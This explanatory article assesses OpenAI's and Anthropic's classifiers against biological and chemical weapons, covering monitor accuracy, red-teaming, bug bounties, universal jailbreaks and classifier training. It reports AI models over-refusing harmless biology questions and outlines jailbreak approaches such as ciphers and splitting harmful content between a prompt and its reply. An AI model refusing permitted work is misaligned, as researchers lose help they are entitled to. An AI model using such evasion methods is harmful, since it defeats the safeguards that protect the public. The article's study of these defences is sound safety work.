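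The precision of 0.647 means that about 35 in every 100 flags were wrong. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the examples were concerning, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated. The two published figures imply that for every 100 concerning examples, the monitor correctly flagged about 84 and also flagged about 46 harmless ones by mistake. The false-positive rate would be about 46% if the set contained equal numbers of concerning and harmless examples, or about 11% if harmless examples outnumbered concerning ones by four to one.

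Either rate would be intolerable on ordinary biology questions, but the harmless examples in this test were chosen to be difficult. The monitor's false-positive rate is surely much lower on real traffic, which includes easy questions such as a pupil's about photosynthesis. But concerning requests are also much rarer there, which lowers precision, the share of blocks that are justified. Precision on real traffic could therefore be higher or lower than 65%.

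OpenAI optimised both stages for high recall, "even at a cost of reduced precision", and accepts that the system will sometimes prevent safe uses. This is an easy choice for the topic classifier. Text that it fails to recognise as biology never reaches the reasoning monitor, so a miss can't be corrected later, while a false alarm only sends the text on for a second check. A false alarm from the reasoning monitor matters more, because it denies someone an answer. OpenAI evidently considers that better than risking help with a biological weapon.

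It is tempting to multiply the two recalls, get 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80, and conclude that the system catches 80% of dangerous content. The correct calculation for a single check has the same shape but needs different numbers:

recall of both stages = (share of dangerous content that the topic classifier passes on) × (share of that content that the reasoning monitor flags)

Multiplying the two published recalls, 0.960 and 0.838, doesn't show how much dangerous content the system would catch in practice. The 0.960 is the topic classifier's recall on all biology, and nearly all biology in ordinary traffic is harmless. Dangerous content might be easier to recognise, because it is full of technical terms, or harder, because someone has disguised it. The 0.838 was measured on a set of hard cases, not on the dangerous content that the topic classifier would pass on in practice. The system also checks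 each turn at several points, so content missed by one check may still be blocked by a later one.

### Specialists, novices and governments

OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers to attack ChatGPT agent as a whole system. All had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They used a pre-release version that combined the trained model with early versions of the monitor. Each chose a scoring sheet based on the threat model and tried to get as many points as possible, and a subject specialist guided the marking.

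They sent in 179 submissions. They believed they had obtained something unsafe in 110 of these, and the other 69 contained conversations they considered safe but thought OpenAI should look at. Sixteen of the 179 scored above the company's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says that before the launch it either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group. Without those counts, readers can't tell how often the experts found a gap in the safeguards and how often they disagreed with OpenAI about what should be allowed.

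Twenty-five of the 69 safe submissions reported over-refusal, in which the model was needlessly cautious about harmless biology. The testers were asked to find dangerous answers, so they presumably came across these cases along the way. The number can't be turned into a rate, but it suggests that a biologist didn't have to look hard to find a case.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on separate tests. It found three weaknesses that defeated some layers of the defence but not all. It also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. It still concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

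Another experiment tested whether the complete system would help people without a background in biology. Contractors trained in other sciences took two one-hour quizzes about creating biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect. The data support that conclusion but do not rule out a modest effect.

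OpenAI cites this result as evidence that users can't gradually piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking answers. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the result, because OpenAI's own threat model includes an attacker who persists for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz can't show what such a person would achieve.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute received early access to prototypes of the system. OpenAI also gave the British institute non-public information, including its policy text and the monitor's written reasoning, which made weaknesses easier to find. Over four rounds of testing and repair, the government testers found seven universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a domain. OpenAI considers these the main danger because they would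 let an attacker keep getting answers for as long as the threat model requires.

OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more tests. The patches show that expert findings were quickly feeding back into the product, but not how many similar weaknesses remained. A small team with good access found seven, which suggests there were others.

OpenAI also used the red teamers to test its account reviews. It sent two days of their traffic through the normal enforcement process, which queued every active red teamer for high-risk human review. Staff then banned them all. This result is encouraging for an approach that depends on catching persistent attackers, but people paid to make dangerous requests all day are among the easiest attackers to detect.

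### The same monitor on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same recall and precision for the monitor as for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI reused the monitor's models without retesting them.

That is partly reasonable, since the taxonomy hadn't changed. But the monitor now had to judge answers from a model trained differently. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as the policy allows, often in general terms, where older models would have refused. This may well produce more answers close to the line between low-risk and high-risk biology, where the monitor had difficulty.

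New red teaming partly filled the gap. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biological fields to attack the version of GPT-5 that software developers use. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours of work over ten days. Most reports contained some content that broke the rules, but OpenAI considered only three specific and practical enough to be useful for weapons development. OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three.

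A larger campaign ran on a public platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were not violations. Examples from the same group share a technique, so the result is evidence about only six techniques.

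The campaign also gave some idea of what an attacker faces in practice, which the April simulation could not. On average, the system blocked one in every four messages from people trying to jailbreak it. At that rate, an attacker who needs weeks of detailed help would accumulate many flags.

The UK institute nevertheless found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. The company argues that anyone developing that attack would have triggered many flags and eventually lost the account. That is plausible for one person using one account, but less reassuring when someone learns a working method from somebody else. This is partly why OpenAI rewards people who report universal jailbreaks.

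GPT-5 was also the first model with High biological capability that OpenAI offered to outside developers. A developer's product may have thousands of users, any of whom could trigger a flag on the developer's account. OpenAI therefore introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user, which lets the company act against one user without cutting off the others. For users it has already flagged, OpenAI may withhold the model's output until the monitor has checked it.

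### Reading the model's activations

By July 2026, when OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models, the system covered cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same two stages, with a reasoning monitor similar to OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-safeguard model. OpenAI had also added a new kind of check to the two more capable models, Sol and Terra.

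OpenAI calls the additions activation classifiers. They are probes, very small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI uses this process for its higher-risk cases and also uses activations to help the topic classifier recognise biology. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new probes for each one.

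OpenAI also published a recall figure for the whole system, which was missing in 2025. Recall was 94.8% on a set of difficult biology examples that subject specialists and employees had checked. The set mixed borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had uncovered, and synthetic examples of behaviour too rare to find in use. Anthropic reported the same detection rate for its nuclear classifier, but on an entirely different test.

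The system card breaks this down into a recall of 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's output. If the overall figure counts an example as caught when either check flags it, which seems the natural reading, the three numbers reveal something about the misses. The prompt check missed 12.3% and the output check 10.3%. If the misses were unrelated, both checks would fail together in only about 1.3% of cases:

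0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 0.013

The system missed 5.2%, about four times as many. Examples that get past one check therefore tend to get past the other. Layers of defence add less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests, particularly when they share a taxonomy and use the same kind of model. To make shared failures less likely, OpenAI trains the guarded model separately from the classifiers.

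Experts also helped OpenAI prepare for its next capability level, "Critical", which includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. The company wrote four scenarios for this, took comments from independent experts and shared the material with selected outside organisations, which led to six new test tasks. In early results, the safeguards had a recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red teamers attempting those tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model released in September 2026, describes a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped refine the scenarios and decide which abilities to watch for.

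### The cost to biologists

OpenAI gave no precision or false-positive rate for the GPT-5.6 monitor. It did measure how often the models themselves, without the monitor, answered harmless questions about advanced biology. The rate was 69.6% for GPT-5.4, 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A scientist using GPT-5.4 would therefore have had trouble getting answers to harmless questions even without a monitor.

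The best published evidence on the safeguarded system comes from BioTIER, a SecureBio test that contains both requests a model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. OpenAI reports the results for the safeguarded versions of two models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model's abilities instead, and OpenAI switched off its biological content filters so that the testers could measure them.

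| Model | Refused, of requests SecureBio marked for refusal | Answered, of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-6 Astra let through about half as many of the requests marked for refusal, but the share of benign requests that it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%, a change that a biologist with harmless questions would have noticed. Its score on Youden's J, the measure used in *RefusalBench*, rose from 0.65 to 0.78, so the safeguards had become better at distinguishing requests marked for refusal from benign ones, as well as stricter. BioTIER counts both evasive answers and outright blocks as refusals.

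Not all of the 17.1% of requests that GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse are failures of the monitor. SecureBio decided which requests should be refused, and its criteria may differ from OpenAI's taxonomy. SecureBio has also noted that answers that don't count as refusals can vary considerably in risk.

In 2025, OpenAI listed "policy gray areas" among the risks that remained despite all its safeguards. Experts don't fully agree on which dual-use technologies to restrict, so the company's boundaries will sometimes conflict with a specialist's judgement and may let some high-risk content through. OpenAI considered this acceptable because its policy is cautious and therefore more likely to cause needless refusals than to allow high-risk content.

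That is a fair answer to the worry about leaks, but resolving the disagreement this way disadvantages scientists who work in the disputed areas. The disagreement also makes the test figures harder to interpret. The hard 2025 test set deliberately included cases on the border between high and low risk, where experts are most likely to differ, so another qualified biologist might have marked some of the monitor's "errors" there as correct. OpenAI hasn't said how often its experts disagreed before they calibrated their labels.

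OpenAI's trusted access scheme gives vetted scientists a version with looser safeguards. The company announced plans for the scheme alongside ChatGPT agent, named it the Life Science Research Special Access Program when it released GPT-5, and had developed it into Trusted Access for Biology Research by July 2026. OpenAI considers applicants' biosafety and security controls as well as their intended use. Successful applicants can get detailed answers on high-risk dual-use biology, but OpenAI still prohibits weaponization and continues its monitoring.

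Trusted access uses information that no classifier can get from a conversation. The same question about a virus can come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone pretending to work in one, and checking the institution is a better way to tell them apart than reading the text more closely. OpenAI acknowledges the drawback that safety then depends partly on the participants' own security.

The scheme also doesn't help researchers whose institutions haven't applied or don't qualify. OpenAI describes it as a programme for vetted organisations, whereas the equivalent programme for cybersecurity accepts individuals who verify their identity. Researchers outside the scheme have to use the public version. In 2026, OpenAI's examples of help that it restricts for ordinary users included troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, both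 of which can be part of legitimate research.

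## Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers: written rules turned into training data

OpenAI has published an outline of its taxonomy and its monitor's test scores, but much less about the examples that train the monitor. Anthropic has published the fullest public account of how to make such examples. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described using a language model to write training examples from a short set of written rules.

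Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers in that study, so the 2025 test results are out of date. The newer classifiers read both sides of a conversation together and use far less compute, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues still trained them on synthetic data made by the same method.

### Two lists of rules

The constitution is two lists in ordinary English, one of harmful content and one of harmless content. Sharma and colleagues published the version for chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the category the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. It also covers ways to evade export controls and suppliers' checks.

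Part of the experts' work was already done, because governments had publicly agreed in the treaty on which chemicals to control. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent that a company could simply copy. The study credits three of its authors with supplying expertise on the areas of harm and names no outside weapons specialists.

The harmless list is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as medicines, cooking, batteries and high-school laboratory work, and harmless subjects outside chemistry, from gardening to string theory. It also includes harmful activities that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as making a fake ID or running a phishing scam. This classifier should let those through because it is meant to recognise only chemical weapons, and other safeguards have to deal with the rest.

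Some of the harmless entries use wording similar to that of the harmful ones, such as "purification of natural gas" and scaling up agricultural production. They are probably there to stop the classifier from reacting to a word like "purification" wherever it appears.

### From rules to labelled examples

A helpful-only model turns the lists into conversations. It writes questions that span the categories, then both harmful and harmless answers to each question. An ordinary model wouldn't work well because it would refuse to write many of the harmful examples.

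Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. If a refusal were left among the harmful answers, the classifier would learn to treat polite refusals as dangerous. Sharma and colleagues therefore use another language model to find and remove accidental refusals.

Text from a single model also tends to sound alike. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly available safety classifier inspired by Anthropic's method, warns that such prompts are too clean and uniform, so a classifier trained on them can look accurate in tests but do worse on real traffic. Sharma and colleagues add variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples, changing the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and rewriting the examples in the style of known jailbreaks. They also combine these changes, which should preserve each example's meaning so that its label still applies.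 Classifiers trained with more kinds of variation or on more data generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive limits.

Automated red teaming supplies more training examples. A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them long conversations. At first, adding these attacks made the classifiers worse. Many of the supposedly successful ones had produced harmful content that didn't answer the original question, which added noise to the training data. Classifiers trained on all the attacks also refused too much. Sharma and colleagues then kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped substantially with what an unrestricted model would have given.

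They balanced these attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. Sharma and colleagues skipped this step for the chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and blurred the boundary. Newly discovered attacks were therefore at most a small part of the training data, most of which came from the written rules.

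The remaining ingredient is a fixed pool of harmless questions and answers. Anthropic collected these from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

### Why the harmless list matters as much as the harmful one

Describing harmless content as well as weapons made Sharma and colleagues' classifiers more robust. They retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, while keeping the fixed pool of benign material, and found that including those examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

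Harmless training examples can help a classifier catch harmful conversations because they let the developer set a lower threshold for flagging. A developer allows only a certain number of false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives some school chemistry questions a score of 0.8. The threshold then has to be above 0.8 to avoid flagging them, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on harmless examples brings the questions down to 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch the attack, although its score hasn't changed.

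Removing any one of the three parts of the harmless list made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, though no single part mattered most for both. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for kinds of question that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives.

That result suggests another explanation for the high false-positive rate on graduate-level chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the rate to small models' limited understanding of chemistry, but the training data may have contained too few examples of what chemists ask. The harmless list mostly covers household, industrial and school chemistry, with little about research. If so, the method needs specialists for the harmless list as much as for the harmful one. Anthropic later had experts comment on a rewritten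 constitution for biology.

*HaloGuard 1.0* extends the idea with a constitution of 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. However, the classifier covers safety in general and reads only the user's message.

### An input classifier and an output classifier

Sharma and colleagues train two classifiers on the synthetic data. The output classifier reads only the model's reply. It blocks many kinds of jailbreak because a harmful answer often looks harmful however the user obtained it. The input classifier reads what the user sends, partly to stop attempts to get around the output classifier.

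For this reason, the input classifier also has to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. The false positives this creates are intentional. For example, someone inventing a language for a novel could trigger the classifier without mentioning chemistry.

The input classifier is a language model that receives the conversation and a description of the task, then predicts the next words of a sentence declaring the conversation harmful or harmless. This works well because the model originally learned to predict words. The output classifier instead has a small added component, called a value head, that converts the model's internal state into a score after every token (a word or part of a word).

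In tests, both classifiers were more accurate when they predicted words than when they used a value head. Sharma and colleagues still chose a value head for the output classifier because it made scoring a reply during generation much simpler. They accepted some loss of accuracy so that users could start reading an answer before it was complete.

The best starting point for either classifier was a model with no safety training. Safety training gives a model a standard of harm that can conflict with the constitution. For example, the model may classify every discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules cover only chemical weapons. Models with additional helpful-only training also did worse, probably for similar reasons.

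### A loss for decisions that cannot be taken back

Each reply in the training data has one label, y, which is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. For a reply t with T tokens, where p_k is the estimate after the first k tokens, the published loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is:

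L(y, t) = λ × L_NTP(t) + L_BCE(y, p_1) + L_BCE(y, p_2) + … + L_BCE(y, p_T)

L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, measures how wrong an estimate is. It equals −log(p) for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is close to zero for a confident correct estimate and very large for a confident mistake. L_NTP is the standard loss for predicting the next token, weighted by λ. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularisation, which discourages the classifier from fitting its training examples too narrowly. The loss trains the classifier to predict, at every point in a reply, whether the complete reply will be harmful.

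The simplest choice for p_k is s_k, the value head's own score at token k. But that doesn't match how the classifier works in use. Once a score goes over the threshold, the system stops the reply, and a lower score at the next token can't undo the decision. What matters is the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues therefore also use a running maximum:

p_k = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_k)

In an invented example, a reply has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The system stops the reply at the second token, even though the last score is below the threshold. The table gives the classification part of the loss under each choice, using natural logarithms.

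| True label of the reply | Loss using each token's own score | Loss using the running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.53 | 2.51 |
| Harmful | 4.27 | 3.02 |

If the reply is harmless, the running maximum increases the loss from the mistaken spike, because the spike counts at the second token and at every token after it. If the reply is harmful, the running maximum reduces the loss. The system has already stopped the reply, so there is no reason to penalise the classifier for a low score afterwards. Both changes bring training closer to what a user would experience.

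The running maximum has a drawback. Only the token with the highest score receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues solve this by starting with the individual scores and gradually moving to the maximum:

p_k = (1 − ω) × s_k + ω × max(s_1, …, s_k)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Giving every token the label of the whole reply causes another problem. If two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, a standard loss of this kind pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. In their later work on probes, they gave most of the weight to the tokens that looked most harmful.

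A classifier can also recognise a harmful reply too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the chemical-weapons system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the problem, they cut the reply off where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model classified 117 of these fragments, or 1.17% of all the attempts, as already containing harmful information. Adding them to the 3.3% that the system never blocked brings the failure rate to at most about 4.5%.

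### Choosing the thresholds

The system blocks a conversation if either classifier's score is over its threshold, so false positives from both classifiers count toward the same limits. A very strict input classifier could produce all the false positives allowed, which would force the output classifier to be lenient. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Besides the limit of half a percentage point on multi-turn WildChat conversations, they allowed a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat questions and a rise of at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a public test of needless refusals.

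Public datasets let outsiders see what the developer agreed to tolerate. Detection is less transparent. Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that did best on their own jailbreak dataset, and they don't describe a separate set of attacks reserved for choosing them. If the same attacks also produced the published detection rate, that rate is inflated, though probably only slightly, since there were only two thresholds to adjust.

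### The bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders money to defeat it. This version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered CBRN weapons in general. About 800 people applied through the security platform HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405. It chose nearly all of them by having another Claude model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The group ranged from professors to newcomers. Their main expertise was in jailbreaking models, which the application form asked about.

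Participants had to find one strategy that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built, offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active participant, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The estimate relies partly on hours reported by 69 participants, who may have overstated them. The widely quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of the range.

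None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One report looked like a complete success at first, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let it keep sending text briefly after the classifier had correctly raised a flag.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition, and it is stronger for fully detailed answers than for partial ones. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, but the bounty required answers to all ten. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. No report contained more than five answers that matched the full detail of an unrestricted model.

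Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised the choice of goal on his blog. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues' answer is that building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model in which every step has to succeed. With an unrestricted AI model, each step has a 95% chance. With the classifiers, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers the chance of success to 50% for that step. On average, the chance per step is:

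0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from 0.95^50, about 8%, to 0.77^50, about two in a million, which is a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. The median reduction in Sharma and colleagues' simulation is about 100,000-fold. Over ten steps, the same assumptions give only about an eightfold reduction, from 60% to 7%.

The size of the benefit thus depends almost entirely on the number of steps and whether they are independent. Sharma and colleagues say the model is only an illustration and that real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. They also think their 60% figure favors the attacker, since it comes from the most successful participant. The model gives a good reason to care more about universal jailbreaks than partial ones, but Willison's objection still applies to anyone who already has some expertise and needs help with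 only a few steps.

The result also depended on the choice of questions. Four reports described a jailbreak that worked on the hardest question, and more than 30 described one that worked on the easiest, so testers might well have found a universal jailbreak for a set of ten easier questions.

The bigger problem was the prototype's refusal rate of about 44%. Alex Robey, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who took part, told MIT Technology Review that "it would frequently refuse to answer basic, non-malicious questions" about biology and chemistry (*Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, Heaven, 2025). No company could sell such a product, so the bounty is evidence only that an extremely cautious classifier can withstand skilled attackers.

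### How the answers were graded

Anthropic automated the grading because there were so many answers to judge. A helpful-only model first answered each forbidden question several times. Another model extracted the key phrases from those answers and grouped them by topic into a rubric, typically with eight to 18 topics. A grader model then counted how many topics a participant's answer covered. In the bounty, an answer succeeded if it earned at least half the points of an average unrestricted answer.

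The rubrics gave points for the right phrases, whether or not the answer would help anyone. Very long answers could collect points through length alone, and general scientific material could match the rubric without addressing the dangerous subject. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited these weaknesses. One submission earned 8 points out of 12, close to the unrestricted model's average of 9.2, but the researchers who read it judged it much less useful to an attacker.

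The bounty therefore probably overstated how much dangerous help participants obtained. Errors in the other direction are also possible, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both. A rubric made from a model's answers contains only what appeared in those answers, so an unusual but effective answer could score poorly. Specialists could tell general knowledge from practical help far better than a list of phrases can, but they couldn't have graded thousands of answers this quickly.

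Unlike a real attacker, participants also learned which of their answers had passed, and they could usually submit once more. But they got paid as soon as they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything more powerful.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts against different defences. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a safety-trained one. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The helpful-only rate was probably so low because participants had changed the questions so much that many prompts no longer asked for the information the rubric checked for. The comparison still suggests that nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers rather than the model's own training.

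### The chemical-weapons version

The study covers three systems, which summaries of it easily run together.

| | Bounty prototype | Improved CBRN version | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Evidence of robustness | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks | Replayed bounty prompts | Machine-generated attacks |
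| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |

Anthropic's best-known figures come from the chemical-weapons version, whose rules were narrower than those of the other two. No system in the study both had a low refusal rate and underwent a long test by people trying to defeat it. The improved CBRN version did better than the prototype on the replayed prompts, but attackers had designed those prompts for the prototype.

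To test the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues combined known jailbreak techniques, methods their own red teamers had discovered, and changes to the text such as translation. They discarded any attack that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered about a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, and at least two, which was a lower standard than in the bounty.

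According to Anthropic's published figures, the classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded in this test from 86% to 4.4%. No single technique got answers to every question.

All those prompts were versions of ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covered many ways of disguising a question but few subjects. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so they didn't change after a refusal, as a human attacker's would.

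Sharma and colleagues held out some attack techniques from training. This tested the input classifiers more strictly than the output classifiers, because a question disguised in an unfamiliar way may still produce a familiar kind of answer. The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many of the held-out attacks damaged the quality of the model's replies and made them look more suspicious.

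The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals on ordinary traffic amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. It was not statistically significant because the sample was too small to measure it well, but the real increase is surely above zero, since adding a classifier can't make the model itself refuse less. If all 19 were extra refusals, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, given sampling error alone.

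The increase was about nine times as large on WildChat's chemistry-related conversations. Sharma and colleagues call this increase relatively moderate and expect it to shrink as models improve.

The classifiers also required 23.7% more computation, mostly to process what users send. In Anthropic's sample, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average reply about 600, so the input classifier processed roughly 97% of the text. Reducing the computation needed to check inputs would therefore save far more than doing the same for replies.

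Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with three prompted classifiers that used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet without further training. One received only instructions, another also reasoned before answering, and the third was given 32 examples. The trained classifiers caught more attacks, caused fewer additional refusals and cost less to run than any of the three. This is good evidence for training on synthetic data, but the published instructions for the simplest prompted classifier describe the task in general terms and don't include the constitution's detailed lists. A prompt containing the full rules might have done better, although it would still have been slower and more expensive than a small trained model.

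### The public demo

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and nearly 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic's analysis focuses on the 339 who got past at least one question. Together, they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline case, which needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used jailbreaks that didn't meet the contest's criteria for a universal one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

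A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that one universal jailbreak had been found in "a bug bounty program". That almost certainly refers to the demo, since the earlier, invitation-only bounty had produced none. The demo and the earlier bounty had different classifiers, questions and participants, so their results don't really conflict. They do show that "no universal jailbreak" means little without the number of hours and the system tested. Mrinank Sharma, who led the research, had told MIT Technology Review when the demo opened that the system wasn't "bulletproof" and that the aim was to make a successful attack take enough effort to deter most people.

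The demo's grader, an ordinary Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of the submissions, rising to 10% for one question. Most participants ran the grader again. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions, and it rechecked the two participants who had stopped one question short of the end.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone had the same target. In normal use, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers, add a newly discovered technique to the training data and retrain. Dennis Klinkhammer, a machine-learning researcher at FOM University of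 Applied Sciences in Cologne, considers speed the main advantage of synthetic data, because nobody has to wait for real examples of a new attack to accumulate.

Retraining helps only when the classifier's input contains the information needed to detect the problem. In later tests, Anthropic found weaknesses that came from judging a question and its answer separately, and more examples of the same kind could not fully make up for that. The company kept its method for generating the data but redesigned the classifiers.

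## Anthropic's second generation: reading both sides of the conversation at lower cost

Anthropic first put constitutional classifiers into its products in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The model launched under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of Anthropic's safety rules. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need this tier and described the decision as a precaution. It wanted the classifiers to stop Claude from helping with long, connected CBRN weapons work, not from stating single facts anyone could look up. It also warned that they might occasionally block legitimate questions.

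Before the release, Anthropic made about 10,000 test prompts by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 questions from a biology expert. The classifiers blocked the prompt or the reply in 99.7% of cases. They also blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic uses these two figures to measure coverage and never expected them to reach 100%, because both tests leave out the most dangerous material. A virologist could reasonably see the 72.3% as a drawback, since it is also the share of questions about their field that Claude would not answer.

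Some customers use Claude without these classifiers. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, one large life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic also offers a version without classifiers to people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, who use it on isolated government networks. All other exemptions together covered only a few hundred people. Anthropic vets applicants by hand, and since November 2025 it has exempted individual employees of large organisations rather than whole organisations. Most biologists therefore had to use the version with classifiers.

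In 2025, Anthropic also planned to search past conversations with slower, more powerful classifiers. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on, so more of the protection depended on the classifiers that run during a conversation.

### What government testers found

Testers, some of whom worked for governments, found requests and replies that looked harmless when the classifiers judged them separately but were harmful in combination. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested successive versions of the classifiers before and after release. Anthropic gave the two organizations prototypes, models with different levels of protection, design documents and its detailed content policy,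 and let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

With that help, they found several weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some individually, but after one discovery it restructured its safeguards, because a fix would have stopped only that attack. An attacker who can watch the scores has a large advantage over a member of the public, so these results are good evidence of where the design was weak, but not of how long an outsider would need to defeat it.

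Anthropic doesn't say whether the restructuring was the change it published four months later, in January 2026. The timing fits, and in describing the new system, Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for testing versions of it.

Jailbreaks of this kind also tend to make Claude's answers worse. Under one, Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32%, and under another it fell to 49%. This difference worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could develop jailbreaks that do less damage to the answers.

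### One classifier for the whole exchange

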